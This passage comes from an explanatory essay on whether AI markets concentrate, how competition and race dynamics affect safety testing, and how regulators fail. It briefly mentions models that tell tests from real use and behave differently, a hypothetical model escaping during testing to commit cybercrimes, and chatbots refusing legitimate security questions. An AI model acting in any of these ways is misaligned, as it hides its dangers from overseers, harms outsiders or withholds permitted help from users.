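where θ is the percentage by which output grows when a firm uses 1% more of those inputs. A ratio of 1.61 means a 61% markup. The answer depends on which costs count as variable. James Traina, in *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?* (2018), added marketing and management costs, which had become a larger part of companies' budgets, and found that most of the increase disappeared. Others accept that large firms have gained national market share but dispute what it means. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter found in 2021 that concentration had fallen in many local markets over the same period. When a national chain opens a shop in a town that had only one, the chain's national share rises and the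 town gets more choice.

Anthropic's accounts for 2025 show why the treatment of costs matters for AI. Its revenue was $4.5 billion and serving customers cost $2.7 billion, which implies that prices were about 67% above the cost of serving. By the reasoning of De Loecker and his colleagues, that markup looks like market power, but the company was heading for a loss of about $5.2 billion because its margins fell far short of covering training and other costs. Any business with large fixed costs needs a high markup to survive. The markup becomes a sign of monopoly when it persists well after those costs have been paid off, and no frontier lab has been profitable for long enough to tell.

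### Falling prices, changing leaders and open-weight models

Falling prices are the strongest evidence against the second premise. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the performance level chosen. Better chips and software account for much of that drop, and even a monopolist would pass on part of the savings. But Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that the leading labs were charging barely more than it cost them to run their models, as firms with near-identical products do when they can undercut each other.

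Prices at the top of the market have held up better. Vercel, whose gateway lets developers send requests to many different models, found in August 2026 that Anthropic received 65% of the spending for 30% of the tokens, so customers paid more than four times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for others. Vercel's customers are mostly programmers, so the figures may not hold elsewhere, and a better product can command a higher price without a monopoly. Buyers do notice the price, though. Willison (2026) reproduces July billing data from the payments company Ramp, in which Anthropic's expensive Fable 5 accounted for 8% and its older Opus 4.8 for 28%, and thinks cost is the likely reason for the gap.

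The lead has also changed often. OpenAI's models dominated sales in 2023, but by the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI. Quality rankings change even faster. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on October 28, 2026, when only selected users could try it. By November 17, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second.

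That rotation shows real competition among the leaders, but not that outsiders can join them. Korinek and Vipra saw xAI as the best evidence of open entry, because Elon Musk founded it in March 2023 and it had one of the three best models within 17 months. Staying at the frontier proved harder than reaching it, even for one of the world's richest people. xAI is now part of SpaceX and rents some of its data centres to other companies, including Anthropic and Google.

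Open-weight models are another check on concentration. The best are Chinese and trail the frontier by some months. Their developers catch up cheaply because they can copy what worked. Denain and Wu found that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on computing for research over about a year, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. One shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

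Once a model's weights are public, any company with enough chips can sell access to the model, and competition between those sellers pushes the price towards the cost of running it. A leading lab can therefore charge a premium only for what open models cannot yet do. The small revenues of Chinese AI firms are weak evidence that open models have failed to limit prices, since a model that people can download free earns its developer little even when it forces rivals to cut prices. But a lead of a few months can be worth a great deal if customers want the best model for writing software and will pay several times more for it.

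### Is concentration built into the technology?

On August 15, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a reply to the investor Gavin Baker on X that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power", for reasons unrelated to regulation. He had already expressed discomfort with the "overnight" and accidental concentration of power in his industry, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026).

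Amodei attributed the concentration to scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers use more computing power. He thought open-weight models were "nowhere near a sufficient solution" because they would shift power towards whoever has the most chips, roughly the frontier labs and perhaps the hardware companies.

He is right that AI rules did not create the concentration. OpenAI and Microsoft had 69% of the market in 2023, almost two years before California passed SB 53. But that share then collapsed without help from regulators, which counts against a simple version of his claim. Whether such rules now add to concentration is a separate question.

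Scaling laws do not by themselves favour a single winner. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), which Amodei (2026) cites as the source of the idea in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, found that a model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used to train it. Doubling C reduces the error by about 3%, and multiplying it by ten reduces it by about 11%. Small reductions in error can bring large gains in what a model can do. Still, the formula implies that a lab with half the leader's computing power will be slightly behind, and one with a thousandth of it will be far behind. That points to a small group of leaders, as does the record so far. Anthropic ended one year with about two-thirds of OpenAI's capacity and overtook it in revenue within months.

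His argument about open weights may become stronger than it is today. The five largest labs were using less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, so plenty of other companies could run an open model. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding capacity faster than everyone else. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, the two start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Their joint share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. The projection is an illustration rather than a forecast, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year, and the two labs cannot outgrow their suppliers indefinitely.

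A much stronger reason to expect a single winner is what Korinek and Vipra call the intelligence feedback loop. A lab with better models can use them to speed up its research, which produces still better models. If progress does not become harder at the same rate, the leader pulls further ahead and the others never catch up. By June 2026, according to Amodei, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, so the first half of the loop exists. The changes of leader later that year suggest that no lab has yet gained a decisive advantage from it. Rivals also have access to strong models, and ideas leak between labs. Market shares would give poor early warning if a lab did gain such an advantage, because it can use its best model for research long before selling it.

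## Would a competitive AI market be safe?

More competition would not fix the other failures of the AI market. Outsiders would still suffer most of the harm from a serious accident, and customers would still struggle to tell a careful lab from a careless one. Competition could also increase the pressure to release models early, because each lab would have more rivals that could take its customers while it tested a model.

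### The cost of an extra month of testing

Suppose a lab has finished a model with a 1% chance of causing a $40 billion accident. Another month of testing would cost the lab $100 million and cut that chance to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $400 million to $200 million, so the test is worth doing for society. But if the lab would bear only a tenth of the harm, testing would save it only $20 million, so it skips the test. The lab would have to bear at least half of the harm for testing to be worth the cost.

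Competition raises the cost of the delay. Suppose staff and computing account for $30 million of the $100 million, and the other $70 million is profit from customers who sign with a rival during the delay. A monopolist has no rivals to lose customers to, so the month costs it about $30 million. If it bore a fifth of the harm, testing would save it $40 million, so it would run the test. A lab with close rivals that bore the same share would not, because the month would cost it $100 million. If the monopolist bore only a tenth of the harm, it would skip the test too, because monopoly lowers the cost of delay without giving a lab any more reason to count the harm to outsiders.

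Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe both problems in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. They write that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Their example is fake intimate imagery, whose victims may never have used the model that produced it. Cases of such imagery, and of fraud and blackmail using AI-generated content, are well documented, but nobody has good figures on how common they are.

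Bengio and colleagues warn that developers who delay for more testing can lose market share to less cautious rivals, and that governments that see AI as a strategic contest face a similar choice between speed and safety. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well these work in the long term.

More labs can also mean less safety research. Suppose a method for catching dangerous behaviour costs $50 million to develop and saves a lab $1 per customer in expected claims. A single lab with 100 million customers would save $100 million, so it would develop the method. Five labs with 20 million customers each would save only $20 million apiece, so none would develop it alone.

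In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, finds this pattern in economic theory but not clearly in the data. Farber and Martin reported in 1986 that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted them.

### What buyers and insurers cannot see

Competition improves the qualities that buyers can judge. If buyers would pay $15 more for a safer model, and the extra safety costs $10 per customer, a careful lab should win their business. But if buyers can't tell which model is safer, they pay the careful lab the same price as a less careful one, and the careful lab earns $10 less per customer. Adding more labs doesn't by itself help buyers judge safety.

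Developers know what went wrong in training and how a model did in internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves. Bengio and colleagues accept that there are good reasons for some secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property and security. The leading companies also have internal models that are more capable than anything outsiders can examine. Even the developers' own knowledge is limited, because some models can distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each. A developer could therefore share every result it has and still mislead a buyer about the danger.

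The gap is smaller for everyday faults. Anyone can look up how often a chatbot invents facts, and reviewers quickly point out unreliable code. Trout thinks business customers have a harder time because they need to know what a model will do once they have built it into their own systems.

Insurers could in principle judge how safe AI labs are on everyone else's behalf, since an insurer that misjudges a lab loses its own money. But they usually set prices from past claims, and there have been no claims for an AI catastrophe. Insurers have coped with rare disasters they had thought about in advance, such as nuclear accidents, but they were unprepared for the September 11 attacks and the long business closures during the Covid-19 pandemic.

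According to Trout, existing insurance policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for any single claim. The biggest AI accidents are therefore mostly uninsured, and a lab won't learn from rising premiums that its next model is more dangerous than the last.

### Developers that could not pay

Even if courts held a lab liable for all the harm it caused, the lab would have too little incentive to prevent that harm if it were judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full. If a $100 million test would halve a 1% risk of a $40 billion accident, it would reduce the expected harm by $200 million. A lab with $5 billion can lose no more than that, so the test would reduce its expected liability by only $25 million, and it would skip the test. A company with $200 billion could pay for the whole accident, so it would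 gain the full $200 million and run the test. If a competition authority broke that company into 40 equal labs, each would have $5 billion and a good reason to skip the test.

To see whether real developers are judgment-proof, Trout asked in late 2025 whether they could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because their survival would have depended on whether investors put in more money or pulled out. Anthropic has grown a lot since then, and took in more than half that amount in a single quarter of 2026. A much larger disaster could still cause more damage than any of these companies could pay for.

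Trout had expected this to be the industry's main problem but concluded that it was not. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. That is only an intuition, and research on environmental damage finds strong evidence that firms with too little to lose take less care.

He puts more weight on firms' struggle to survive. A start-up that loses money every month is more likely to fail because its investors give up than because of a rare accident. In a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, a firm takes even less care than its limited assets would suggest if its main worry is poor profits, but it can take more care than is efficient if its main worry is a ruinous lawsuit. Studies of real companies have linked low profit margins to less safe products and more workplace injuries.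 Since competition tends to reduce margins, it could make safety worse even while saving customers money.

### A model of the race

The problem discussed so far is that labs do not bear enough of the harm. But *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed that a race between developers can be dangerous even when a disaster would be the worst possible outcome for them.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

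A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Take the case where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. No team wants to change its choice once the gain equals the loss:

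s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, which gives s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

Safety falls as the number of teams rises because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose from making its own AI more dangerous, while the benefit of reducing safety stays the same. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and five teams each choose one fifth.

Using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster comes out as follows:

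| What each team knows | μ | e | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| Its own capability | 5 | 0.5 | 3.0% | 1.3% |

In the last row, extra teams make the race safer. A team that knows its own capability x chooses a safety level of x ÷ (en − e + 1), again up to 1, so only weak teams take risks. When e = 0.5, the capability at which a team stops taking risks is 1.5 with one rival and 3 with four rivals. With μ = 5, both teams in a two-team race fall below this threshold 9% of the time, and all the teams in a five-team race do so 8% of the time. When all five fall below it, the best of them is usually close to the threshold and takes only a small risk. The result therefore reverses when skill matters much more than cutting corners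 and teams keep their capabilities private.

Knowing teams' capabilities can also increase the risk. In the first row, the risk with two teams rises from 50% to 67% whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's capability is public. In the public case, the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead over the second team allows.

The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and it covers only one race with one winner. Nobody has measured μ or e for real labs. The frequent changes of leader in 2026 suggest that losing a round does a lab fairly little harm, which would make e low. But many heads of AI companies have said that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) could decide humanity's future. Executives who believe that may race as if e were close to 1, even if market shares suggest a lower value.

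### What later models changed

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out that in Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety only once. Newer models let labs choose how fast to go or when to stop, and some let them respond to each other along the way.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that labs divide their computing power between serving customers and researching stronger models, with a fixed 5% for safety. A lab that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's future profits. In an illustrative calculation, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

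The 75% is an input that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then adjusted the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at the speed in that example. The calculation is therefore useful for comparing different numbers of labs, but it is not evidence that the true risk is near 75%.

It also separates two causes of the danger. Each of three labs counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds, and each wants the prize. If finishing early did not help a lab win the prize, the risk would drop from 75% to 12%. If the labs still competed for the prize but counted all the hazard from their own research, the risk would drop to 33%. Either change has a large effect because each cause makes the other worse. A common limit on research, set to maximise the labs' joint profits, would cut the risk to 6%, though antitrust law could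 stop rivals from agreeing on one themselves.

Requiring more safety work helps less than one might expect. When Gan raised every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk fell only from 75% to about 54%, because the labs used part of the extra safety to go faster and raised their research share from 50% to 75%.

These figures are based on the assumption that adding a lab leaves the industry's total hazard unchanged if every lab keeps to the same pace. Gan also tried a version in which each new lab brings its own hazard. In that version, each lab may do less research as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rose in every case he calculated, from one lab to five.

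If all labs published their findings on capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace of the common limit. Real labs publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

Racing is not inevitable in the other models either. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms that choose how fast to advance. According to Gan's summary, a race goes on forever if the risk is low and is ruled out if the risk is high, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms decide when to stop advancing, and competition pushes them to the model's upper limit only under particular conditions.

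Experiments offer some evidence on how people behave in such a race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game by Domingos and Han in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe move costs money and advances a company 1 step. An unsafe move advances it 1.5 steps but raises the chance that it loses everything at the end. A company one step behind a rival that plays safe can catch up by making two unsafe moves.

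In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. A company's board has more time to think and more to lose than a player in a game. Still, the finding suggests watching the labs that are falling behind as closely as the leader.

Labs can also cause a disaster even if they aren't trying to beat each other. If each lab has a 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, the chance that at least one of five independent labs does so is 23%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Labs that use similar tests would tend to make the same mistakes, so the true increase would be smaller.

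### Where the market already rewards safety

Sceptics of regulation reply that a lab which harms people loses customers, gets sued and pays more for insurance. Trout finds that this is true of some accidents and not of others, depending on who gets hurt and how often. His examples include:

| | Customers suffer | Outsiders suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a chatbot's faulty advice | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work |
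| Rare and above $100 million | A coding agent's bug shuts down a major platform | A model escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes |

Market incentives are strongest in the top left. Customers want reliable products, so a lab that stopped its models from inventing facts would gain a large advantage over its rivals. In theory, competition between close substitutes can even produce too much safety. Liability matters more when the victims are outsiders, but ordinary insurance probably covers most of the small claims so far, including those over copyright. Some AI vendors promise to cover copyright claims against their customers, and insurers have begun to sell cover for small and medium-sized AI failures. Even here there are gaps, because someone whose delusions a chatbot reinforces can't be expected to shop around for a safer one.

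The incentives are weakest in the bottom right, partly because a good record is weak evidence of how likely rare events are. If a careless lab has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a careful lab 0.5%, the careless lab still has a 90% chance of going ten years without one, against 95% for the careful lab. Even customers who cared about harm to strangers could hardly tell the two labs apart by their records.

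Trout's evidence that labs neglect such risks includes reports that companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling superhuman AI. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research prioritized more. Fewer said "much more" when the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. The survey is suggestive at best, because researchers' opinions do not show how much safety spending would be worth its cost.

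Fear for the industry's reputation is a better reason to expect restraint. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, that fear led American nuclear operators to found an institute that inspects plants and shares its findings with the industry's own insurer. The institute substantially raised safety standards. But the operators acted only after the accident, and a federal regulator had the power to revoke their licences.

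In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one participant predicted that AI developers would want to avoid an accident like Three Mile Island, and that avoiding one would take only "a little bit of coordination". Another thought competitive pressure would lead firms to release models even when they privately expected serious harm.

Shared reputation also gives each lab less reason to prevent accidents as the number of labs grows. Suppose an accident would cost the whole industry $100 billion in lost business, and a $100 million test would halve a 1% risk of one. A monopolist would pay for the test because it would save $500 million in expected losses. One of five equal labs would save $100 million and just break even, while one of ten would save $50 million and skip the test.

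A monopoly would not be safe either. Bengio and colleagues warn that when hospitals, banks and schools all rely on a few models, a single fault can affect all of them at once. Having more developers would reduce this risk, though models from different companies may share some weaknesses. A government might also feel forced to rescue a lab that the economy could not do without, and a lab that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful.

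Competition does not always produce a race to the bottom. Drug companies compete fiercely to be first but rarely cut corners on safety, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). It attributes this to the extensive tests regulators demand before a drug goes on sale, patients' and doctors' preference for medicines with a proven record, and further incentives from insurance. AI developers faced little of this pressure in 2025. The disclosure laws in California and New York require far less of them than drug companies must do before selling a medicine.

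## How can a regulator make things worse?

A drug regulator can stop a company from cutting corners, but it can also keep a good medicine from patients for years. The third premise, that ineffective agencies may create distortions of their own, is about harm the regulator causes. An agency may pursue its own goals, lack knowledge, act at the wrong time, fear the wrong mistake or serve the industry it regulates. Most of the evidence for these failures comes from industries much older than AI.

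### Agencies without customers

A firm eventually runs out of money if nobody wants what it makes, but an agency can carry on, and Wolf built his theory of non-market failure on that difference. An agency's output, such as safer products or better-educated children, is so hard to measure that national accounts value it at what it cost to produce. An agency rarely has a rival, and there is no reliable way to close one that fails. Politicians also tend to gain more from publicising a problem and passing a law than from making the law work.

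Wolf's central idea is the internality, a private goal that an agency uses to judge its own staff when it cannot measure the public benefit. In 1972 the head of the US Navy told his commanders that their spending targets had risen by over $400 million and that they had to meet them, because a shortfall might lower the next year's ceiling. The Postal Service based postmasters' pay on how many employees, branch offices and trucks they had. An AI testing agency could similarly judge its staff by how many models they tested, whether or not the tests found anything.

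Wolf also expected public bodies to spend more than they needed to, and their costs to rise over time. He could cite only a few direct comparisons with private firms, in fire protection and refuse collection. The last two items on his list were derived externalities, which are side effects of the policy, and distributional inequity, as when an agency gives valuable licences to some people and not to others. An AI rule could have a derived externality if it made commercial chatbots refuse legitimate questions about computer security. Programmers might then turn to open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

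The theory explains why an agency might fail but not how likely that is. Wolf conceded that firms also have internalities, or internal goals that diverge from their official purpose, but argued that customers and competitors limit them. That limit is weaker for a lab that depends on investors' money. Anthropic was heading for a large loss in 2025, so for a while it could pursue goals its customers were not paying for, whether safety research or growth for its own sake.

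### What a regulator cannot know

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody can collect all the knowledge an economy depends on, because much of it consists of details that only the people on the spot know. Prices let people respond to that knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know what caused the shortage.

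Hayek's argument against central planning can help a regulator decide how much detail to put in a rule. It does not show that government should leave externalities alone, because the price of an AI model contains no information about the harm the model might do to strangers. Suppose a regulator wants two labs to halve their accident risk. Lab A can do it by restricting who uses its model, for $20 million, or by extra testing, for $80 million. For Lab B, the costs are reversed. A rule that requires extra testing costs the two labs $100 million, while a rule that sets the target and lets each lab choose its method costs them $40 million. The regulator can get the cheaper result without knowing either lab's costs. But it must measure the remaining risk, and nobody can yet do that well for catastrophic AI accidents.

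Timing makes a regulator's lack of knowledge worse. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Suppose there is an even chance that a new kind of AI agent will do $100 billion of damage in a few years. A rule adopted today would prevent the damage and cost $20 billion. If government waits, it will learn whether the danger is real before any damage occurs, and pay for a rule only if one is needed. If a late rule costs $30 billion, waiting costs $15 billion on average, which is less than acting now. If businesses have become so dependent on the agents that a late rule costs $60 billion, waiting costs $30 billion on average, and government should act now.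 This calculation makes waiting look better than it is, because the first clear warning might be the accident itself.

Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to reverse. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Rules can also be hard to reverse. The Atomic Energy Commission's preference for proven reactor designs helped keep the industry on one type for decades.

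### The mistake an agency gets blamed for

An agency that approves products can err by approving a harmful one or by delaying a good one. The victims of a harmful product can be identified, and their families testify before Congress, but the people who would have benefited from a delayed product may never find out. Officials who want to keep their jobs will therefore worry more about approving a harmful product.

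Suppose a medicine has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives over the next year and a 10% chance of killing 2,000 people. A year-long trial would show which it does. Approving the medicine now saves 900 − 200 = 700 lives on average. But if officials give five times as much weight to a death they would be blamed for, they count the 200 expected deaths as 1,000, which is more than the 900 expected lives saved, so they wait for the trial.

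The standard evidence that a regulator can make things worse comes from American drug law. Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. In 1962 Congress responded to the disaster by requiring drug companies to prove that new medicines worked. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half since then, and he concluded that patients had lost more than they had gained. Critics replied that the decline had started before 1962 and that the number of new drugs had also fallen in other countries.

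The bias towards delay can also weaken when the people it harms organise. AIDS patients protested outside the FDA in 1988, and the agency gave people with serious illnesses earlier access to experimental drugs. From 1992, drug companies' fees paid for more reviewers, which shortened the wait for approval.

### Capture, and how to prove it

A captured regulator may know which rules would serve the public, but it serves the industry instead. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can give an industry subsidies, keep out new firms, hold back substitutes and fix prices. Suppose a rule transfers $100 million a year from 100 million customers to five firms. Each customer loses $1, too little to justify writing to Congress, while each firm gains $20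 million, enough to pay for many lobbyists.

Peltzman made the theory less absolute in 1976. In his model a politician wants support from customers, who dislike high prices, as well as from firms, which like high profits. For example, suppose a product costs $10 to make, and at a price of p dollars the industry's profit in millions is (p − 10)(50 − p). A monopolist would charge $30 and earn $400 million. Now suppose that each dollar added to the price loses the politician as much support among customers as $20 million of profit wins from the industry. The politician's net support is

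(p − 10)(50 − p) − 20(p − 10) = (p − 10)(30 − p),

which is highest at a price of $20. The industry earns $300 million, better than it would do under competition but worse than a monopoly. Near $30, another dollar on the price adds almost nothing to profit but still annoys customers, so the politician stops short of the monopoly price.

Wolf thought Stigler had overstated his case. He agreed that industries often take over existing agencies, but pointed out that governments rarely create an agency without first arguing that a market has failed or treated people unfairly.

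Stigler and Peltzman were mainly concerned with rules that protect an industry from competition. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), also wanted scholars to look for capture that weakens rules, for example by getting officials to stop enforcing them. Carpenter calls this corrosive capture. The distinction matters for AI because the two kinds of capture call for opposite remedies. If large labs have obtained rules that keep out rivals, government should remove those rules, but if the labs have weakened safety rules, government should strengthen them.

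Carpenter and Moss also complained that writers diagnose capture too easily. They wanted writers to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. It isn't enough to show that the industry gains from a rule, because the public can gain too, as drivers did from seat-belt laws that also benefited seat-belt manufacturers.

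### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which Stigler used as an example, is one of the clearest cases of a regulator that made a market worse. In 1938 Congress gave the existing airlines permanent rights to their routes. Any new airline that wanted to fly between states had to convince the board that the public needed it, and established airlines could object at the hearings. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies seeking to enter the scheduled domestic industry and approved none of them. Meanwhile, mergers reduced the original 16 trunk airlines to ten.

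The board had no control over flights within a single state. In the mid-1970s a passenger could fly the 338 miles from Los Angeles to San Francisco for about $19. The 399-mile route from Boston to Washington, which the board did control, cost about $42, nearly twice as much per mile.

The airlines spent most of the difference on competing for passengers instead of keeping it as profit. Since they could not cut fares, they offered better meals and more frequent flights, and in the early 1970s about half their seats were empty. If it costs $6,000 to fly a plane with 100 seats, the cost per passenger is $120 when the plane is half full and $80 when it is three-quarters full. Much of what passengers overpaid therefore paid for empty seats, which did little good for them or the airlines.

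In 1977 President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to chair the board, and he began to approve discount fares and new routes. The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 phased out the board's power over routes by the end of 1981 and over fares a year later, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Dozens of new airlines started flying, and Southwest, which had operated only within Texas, expanded to other states.

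The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in 2006 that the median fare had fallen by almost 40% since 1980, after adjusting for inflation. Deregulation did not cause all of this drop, since fares had also fallen under the board as jets replaced propeller planes. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated that fares were about a fifth lower than they would have been under continued regulation. Passengers on some short routes with little traffic gained less or paid more.

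Most of the new airlines soon failed or sold to larger ones, and so did some old ones, including Pan Am. By the mid-2010s four airlines carried about 80% of domestic passengers. That supports the second premise, that markets left alone tend to concentrate. But the board had also kept the market concentrated, at higher fares.

Several things led the board to keep new airlines out. Everyone would have noticed if a new airline had gone bankrupt and stranded its passengers, but nobody missed an airline that had never existed. The established airlines also knew their own costs far better than the board did. They opposed applicants at hearings year after year, which comes close to the proof of capture that Carpenter and Moss demand. But capture doesn't explain everything. Most large airlines opposed deregulation, and an agency that existed only to serve them would not have led the campaign to abolish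 its own powers.

### The same industry's safety regulators

Safety regulation, which the 1978 act left in place, had a very different result. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, pilots and airlines. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airline killed more than one person, although these airlines carried billions of passengers.

Better engines and navigation deserve part of the credit, and airlines have their own strong reasons to avoid crashes. Even so, several features of the system address the failures that Wolf and others described. Crashes are public and easy to count, so the FAA's performance is easier to measure than most agencies'. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It doesn't issue the rules or certify the planes, so it has no earlier decisions to defend and can criticise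 the FAA. Since 1976 pilots and controllers have also been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which brings in some of the dispersed knowledge that a regulator would otherwise lack.

The FAA has also failed badly. It let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max, and in 2018 and 2019 two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67. Investigators found thousands of earlier close encounters in records the FAA already had.

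The contrast between the Civil Aeronautics Board and the FAA suggests that a regulator's task matters more than its industry. The board had to decide how many airlines the country needed, which open competition could have determined. The FAA had to make flying safe, and passengers cannot inspect an engine before they board. AI safety testing is more like the FAA's task, but it is harder because planes make millions of flights that reveal their faults, while new AI models replace old ones within months.

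### Industry influence on AI policy

The most detailed study of capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). It is based on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. The interviewees included academics, think-tank staff and two people who had worked in Congress. Four of the interviews were with experts from the EU or Britain. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues asked them what AI regulation should achieve, showed them a list of ways companies can influence policy, and asked which mattered most in AI.

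| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies warn that regulation would lose the US an arms race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings and dinners |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Companies fund research centres and supply computing power |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
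| Status | 7 | Politicians defer to celebrated executives |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm promises to fund candidates who share its views |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Companies slow down the work of standards committees |

Public records support part of this account. In 2023, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120%, and industry had hired 85% of them. In the same year, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry. The study also describes how Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company.

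Yet most of the interviewees did not think companies had captured US AI policy. The majority were more afraid of weak rules, or none, than of rules that shut out competitors. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition. One said AI companies were not seeking protection because their products were not yet a commercial success. That reason no longer applies, now that Anthropic earns over $11 billion in a quarter. Another said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

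The study shows which channels informed outsiders noticed, but not how much any channel changed policy. The interviewees were not a random sample, and a list of channels may have prompted some of their answers. Wei and colleagues also looked only for harmful influence, and did so when the United States, Britain and the EU were not yet enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI.

Their main remedy is to build expertise in government and civil society, so that officials do not have to take a company's word for what its models can do. They also recommend non-industry funding for academics and auditors, stricter checks on officials who move to AI companies, and a role for outside groups before anyone drafts a law. Most interviewees doubted that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would be enough, and many thought little could be done about status. The main remedy also has a drawback, because companies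 sometimes pay for the experts. One former congressional staffer said that technical staff made offices less likely to support the most extreme regulation, which could mean better rules or weaker ones.

### How much AI agencies can do

The US government spends little on AI expertise. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which tests frontier models, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That budget would have paid for less than a day of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

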